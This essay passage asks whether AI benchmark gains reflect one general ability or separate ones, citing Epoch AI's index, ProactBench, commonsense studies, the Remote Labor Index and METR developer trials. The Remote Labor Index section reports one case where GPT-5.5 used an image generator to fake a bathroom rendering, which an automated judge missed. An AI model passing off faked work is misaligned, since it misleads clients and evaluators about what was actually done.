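Now suppose all developers move money from science to coding at the same time. In the contingent world, new models gain on coding tests but not on science tests. The correlation among the new models can still be 0.8, because the shift affects them all equally. But on a plot of science against coding, they lie on a lower line than the older models, with the same slope and scatter. In the deep world, science scores rise too, and the new models stay on the old line. This test requires knowing what developers spent their money on, which is harder to find out than their models'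 scores.

### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI looked for signs of specialization in the data behind its capabilities index. The leading principal component, which measures general strength, accounts for about half the variance. In a parallel analysis, the second component is borderline significant and the rest are consistent with noise.

The second component has large positive weights on tests in which an agent does office work or operates a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on a video test (−0.35) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems (−0.26). The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because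 Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

The borderline significance is a weak objection, since parallel analysis is strict with any component that follows a strong first one. Epoch AI's handling of missing scores is a bigger concern. It filled each gap using the five most similar models, and if a Claude model's nearest neighbors are other Claude models, this would make the family look more alike than it is. Models from one developer also share data and methods, so they could share strengths that nobody deliberately pursued.

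The same contrast also appears in newer models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's general index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's 170 on the mathematics index is a record, but it trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. This makes it less likely that the original pattern was due to chance. But GPT-5 scores about 150 on the general index, so the three-point gap in software engineering is small compared with the overall gains in both companies' models.

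### The best case for each explanation

The history of language models is the best argument for a single general ability. According to Epoch AI, models that had only learned to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text overtook specialized models on one language task after another. A newer example comes from robotics. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which simulates a two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

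If that skill came from general improvement, it is what the deep explanation predicts. However, a model with no training on particular robot tasks could still have been trained extensively on others, and Anthropic doesn't rule that out in the quoted passage.

The case for many separate abilities rests on developers' heavy spending on specialized data, such as practice environments for particular industries. That spending would make little sense if general training improved every ability anyway. The coding models discussed above, which improved on SWE-bench but not on neighboring tasks, also fit this explanation. An older example is AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Epoch AI points out, though, that specialized training might itself generalize well, in which case the spending would be weak evidence for separate abilities.

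My reading of these cases would be too strong if it picked a winner, since most of the evidence fits a mixture.

Contingent and deep worlds lead to different forecasts. In a contingent world, capabilities can keep improving across the board, but someone has to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so progress would slow if investment did. In a deep world, tasks that nobody pays to improve also get better.

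### Tests of something unusual

Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. This is hard partly because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on needs that the user has implied but not stated, which few benchmarks cover. In one dialogue, a user who has finished preparing for an event mentions loading a hatchback the next day. A good answer suggests packing the car in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first, while a polite goodbye fails. Recovery is the paper's term for this kind of help after a finished task. Two other measures, Emergent and Critical, cover unstated needs earlier in the conversation.

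One language model plans each dialogue and writes the scoring rule before the tested model answers. Another plays the user, and the tested model sees only the conversation. Across 16 models, six standard benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.83 with one another. Emergent and Critical correlate about as strongly with these benchmarks, at 0.80 and 0.86, but Recovery's average correlation with them is only 0.51. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.08 to 0.57.

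Noise from the limited number of test items can't explain the gap. Recovery has 191 scored turns, so a pass rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. For noise alone to lower a correlation from 0.83 to 0.51, the models' pass rates would need a standard deviation below 3 points. The pass rates range from 1.0% to 37.2%, which implies a standard deviation of at least 6.6 points.

The shape of the relation probably explains some of the gap between 0.83 and 0.51. Fourteen of the 16 models pass fewer than 20% of the Recovery turns, so most scores are bunched near the bottom of the scale. If 16 invented models lie on a perfect straight line on logit axes, with scores from 20% to 95% on A and from 1% to 37% on B, the Pearson correlation of their raw scores is only 0.86. That loss is sizable, but too small to explain the whole gap.

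The changes in rank are more convincing. Kimi K2.6 ranks sixth on ProactBench overall but 13th on Recovery. On Recovery it falls behind GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B, both of which it beats on every standard benchmark. GPT-5.5 passes 37.2% of the Recovery turns and Kimi K2.6 passes 7.4%, though the two score similarly on several coding and mathematics tests. The size of GPT-5.5's lead is less certain, because a closely related model, GPT-5.4, was both planner and judge. On a subsample, GPT-5.5 led the runner-up by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

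Sixteen models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.51, for example, has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.80. Harfi and colleagues also note that none of the six correlations with Recovery is significant after correction for multiple tests, but with so few models, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the correlations are near zero.

The evidence may also be biased because, Epoch AI suspects, benchmarks on which top models do badly get more attention. Suppose research teams run 20 unusual tests on 16 models each, and every test's true correlation with a standard benchmark is 0.83. The lowest of the 20 observed correlations would typically be just under 0.6. If only that test became well known, it would look like evidence of a separate ability. ProactBench does report all three of its measures, including the two that behave like ordinary benchmarks.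 Researchers could test for a separate ability more fairly by choosing a list of unusual tasks before running any model, then publishing every result.

Even a real gap on Recovery may not reflect a missing ability. When Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring rule as an instruction, human raters preferred its new answers to its usual ones in 80% of 144 comparisons. They conclude that the deficit is "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling". That conclusion may be too strong, because the rule was written for the particular dialogue and could reveal which detail matters. A general instruction to offer one useful next step would be a cleaner test. If it worked as well, the gap on Recovery would be compatible with a single ability that developers had not directed at this kind of help.

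### Predicting tasks outside the benchmark

Another approach is to check whether scores on a benchmark predict performance on other tasks that require the skill it is named after. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) does this for common sense. It tests 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as keeping track of a character's false beliefs or recognizing an indirect request.

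In the raw results, commonsense scores predicted performance on False Beliefs and on TRIP, a test about the consequences of physical actions, but predicted performance on most of the other tasks much less well. Models moved an average of six places between a commonsense ranking and a task ranking, compared with the 7.7 places expected if the two rankings of 23 models were unrelated.

Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for each model's size, family and scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense. After they corrected for multiple tests, no commonsense benchmark was still significantly associated with any task.

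They acknowledge that the study has little power to detect such associations. Adjusting for size, six families and other scores uses up at least seven of the 23 observations. A remaining correlation would then have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant in a single test, and about 0.73 if it were the only real one among all 64 pairs. Some tasks are also tiny. One has 31 items, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 points.

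Commonsense scores were more useful in a different analysis, in which the researchers fitted a model to five families and predicted the scores of the sixth. For False Beliefs, predictions from size and the unrelated benchmarks alone were worse than guessing the average, but adding commonsense scores brought R² to 0.48. For TRIP, adding them raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. So commonsense scores do help predict performance on some tasks, though six families are too few to be sure how much.

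The results don't fully fit either explanation. If there were one general ability, commonsense scores should add little once general strength is held constant, as the adjusted correlations suggest they do. But raw scores should also predict all eight tasks reasonably well, and they don't. If there were separate social, physical and linguistic abilities, benchmarks should best predict tasks in their own area, but overall, benchmarks and tasks from the same area correlated less than those from different areas. If developers do improve some abilities separately, those may not be the ones that benchmark names suggest.

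### Freelance projects

Progress on paid work is closer to what most people mean by general progress. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done them for clients. They include architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

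| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% | About 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July results are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

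Standard scores predicted the direction of this rise but not its timing. Google's release table for Gemini 3 showed the model leading on nineteen benchmarks, but Gemini 3 Pro's automation rate was 1.25%, or three projects. A forecaster who plotted automation rates against benchmark scores at that point would have seen an almost flat line and might have concluded that benchmark gains did not make models better at paid work.

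The later jump looks less abrupt on a logit scale. The best rate rose by about 1.5 points a month from October 2025 to July 2026, then by more than 6 points a month until November. In logits, the monthly gain increased by only about half, from 0.22 to 0.33.

Standard scores also did not show how far apart the November models would be on freelance projects. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Newsbricks gives 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This order is compatible with the automation rates, but Fable 5.2's lead on freelance projects is much larger, at about 20 points, or five standard errors. Some other tests could not have shown such a lead because scores are already close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

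If a project were like the earlier task with 20 steps that must all succeed, automation rates of 2.5%, 21% and 41.3% would correspond to success rates of 83%, 92.5% and 95.7% on each step. But the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as human completion time rises, as we would expect if longer projects simply had more such steps. Success may depend instead on whether a project includes one thing the model can't do. These models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, yet they finished some hours-long coding work in minutes.

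Specialization by developer doesn't explain the gap well either. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both come from Anthropic, yet Opus 5.5 has about the same automation rate as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize each draft. It allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. Without results from older models in the same setup, we can't separate the contribution of the models from that of the tools.

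The same round exposed a problem with automated grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, whose combined rate was 3.3%. On newer models it scored far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so an automatically graded benchmark can keep models in roughly the right order even when its scores no longer match what a client would accept.

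The size of any of these gains depends on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a higher score is evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. In Epoch's index, the size of each step comes from the assumed logistic curve. Benchmark makers also choose tests that separate the models available at the time, which can make progress appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration. It is therefore safer to ask whether models with higher benchmark scores also complete more projects than to ask whether performance on paid work has improved "as much as" benchmark scores.

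Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available credit. In a later round, none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Partial credit and a pass mark can give very different impressions of the same work.

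The leading model can also differ between tests of professional work. On Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit for multi-step assignments, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Fable 5.2's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, so the scores aren't quite comparable.

### Software developers at work

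A model can also help people without finishing whole projects alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measured this in a randomized trial in early 2025, after coding benchmark scores had been rising quickly for years. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

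METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the returning developers, AI now cut the time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new ones, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. If we treat the earlier and later results for the original group as independent, the change is about 2.3 standard errors, so something probably improved.

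METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for this reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If AI halved the time for a fifth of all tasks and saved 4% on the rest, the true average saving for tasks of equal length would be about 13%. If developers held back that fifth, the experiment would find a saving of only 4%.

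*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, also suggests this. It found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew that such estimates had been far from measured results.

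Part of the gap between coding benchmarks and useful coding comes from what the tests check. In another METR study, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected roughly half of them. Passing tests shows that a patch works in the cases tested, but a maintainer also has to maintain the code afterwards. The agents couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable patches.

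### Delay or failure

A weak link between benchmarks and practical work at one date can mean that the gains won't carry over, or that they haven't done so yet. Here is an invented benchmark A with two possible versions of B, in percent:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 18 | 50 | 82 | 95 | 99 |
| B, two years behind A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 50 | 82 |
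| B, with a limit of 20% | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 19 |

In both cases, a gain of 45 points on A over the first two years comes with a gain of about 5 points on B. By the time the two cases clearly differ, A is close to its ceiling and no longer much use for predicting B. The Remote Labor Index has followed the delayed pattern so far, and several of the benchmarks that might have predicted its rise are now nearly at their maximum scores.

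A delay can have ordinary causes. A project may fail until the last missing skill is in place, tools such as scaffolds take time to build, and people need practice before a new tool saves them time.

Measuring progress below the pass mark can show sooner whether a predicted gain is delayed or the prediction has failed. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI results. Newer models were improving steadily even though almost none of their work was acceptable, and within about a year the automation rate had risen sharply. If the comparisons had shown no improvement while scores on A rose, a failed prediction would have been the better guess.

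Researchers can also rerun older models with the latest tools. If their results on B improve, the tools were part of the delay. If they don't, but newer models do well in the same setup, the improvement came from the models. A forecaster can make the test firmer by stating in advance how long the delay should be and what score on B would count against the forecast, because otherwise any poor result on B can be blamed on the delay.

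A delayed gain on B isn't enough to tell which of Epoch AI's two worlds we are in. Scores on B may rise late because a general ability has finally passed the threshold, or because developers noticed the gap and trained for that kind of work. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private, which protects against leaked answers but not against training on similar freelance jobs. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need to test several generations of models in the same setup, with human judges, on kinds of paid work that developers have had no reason to target.
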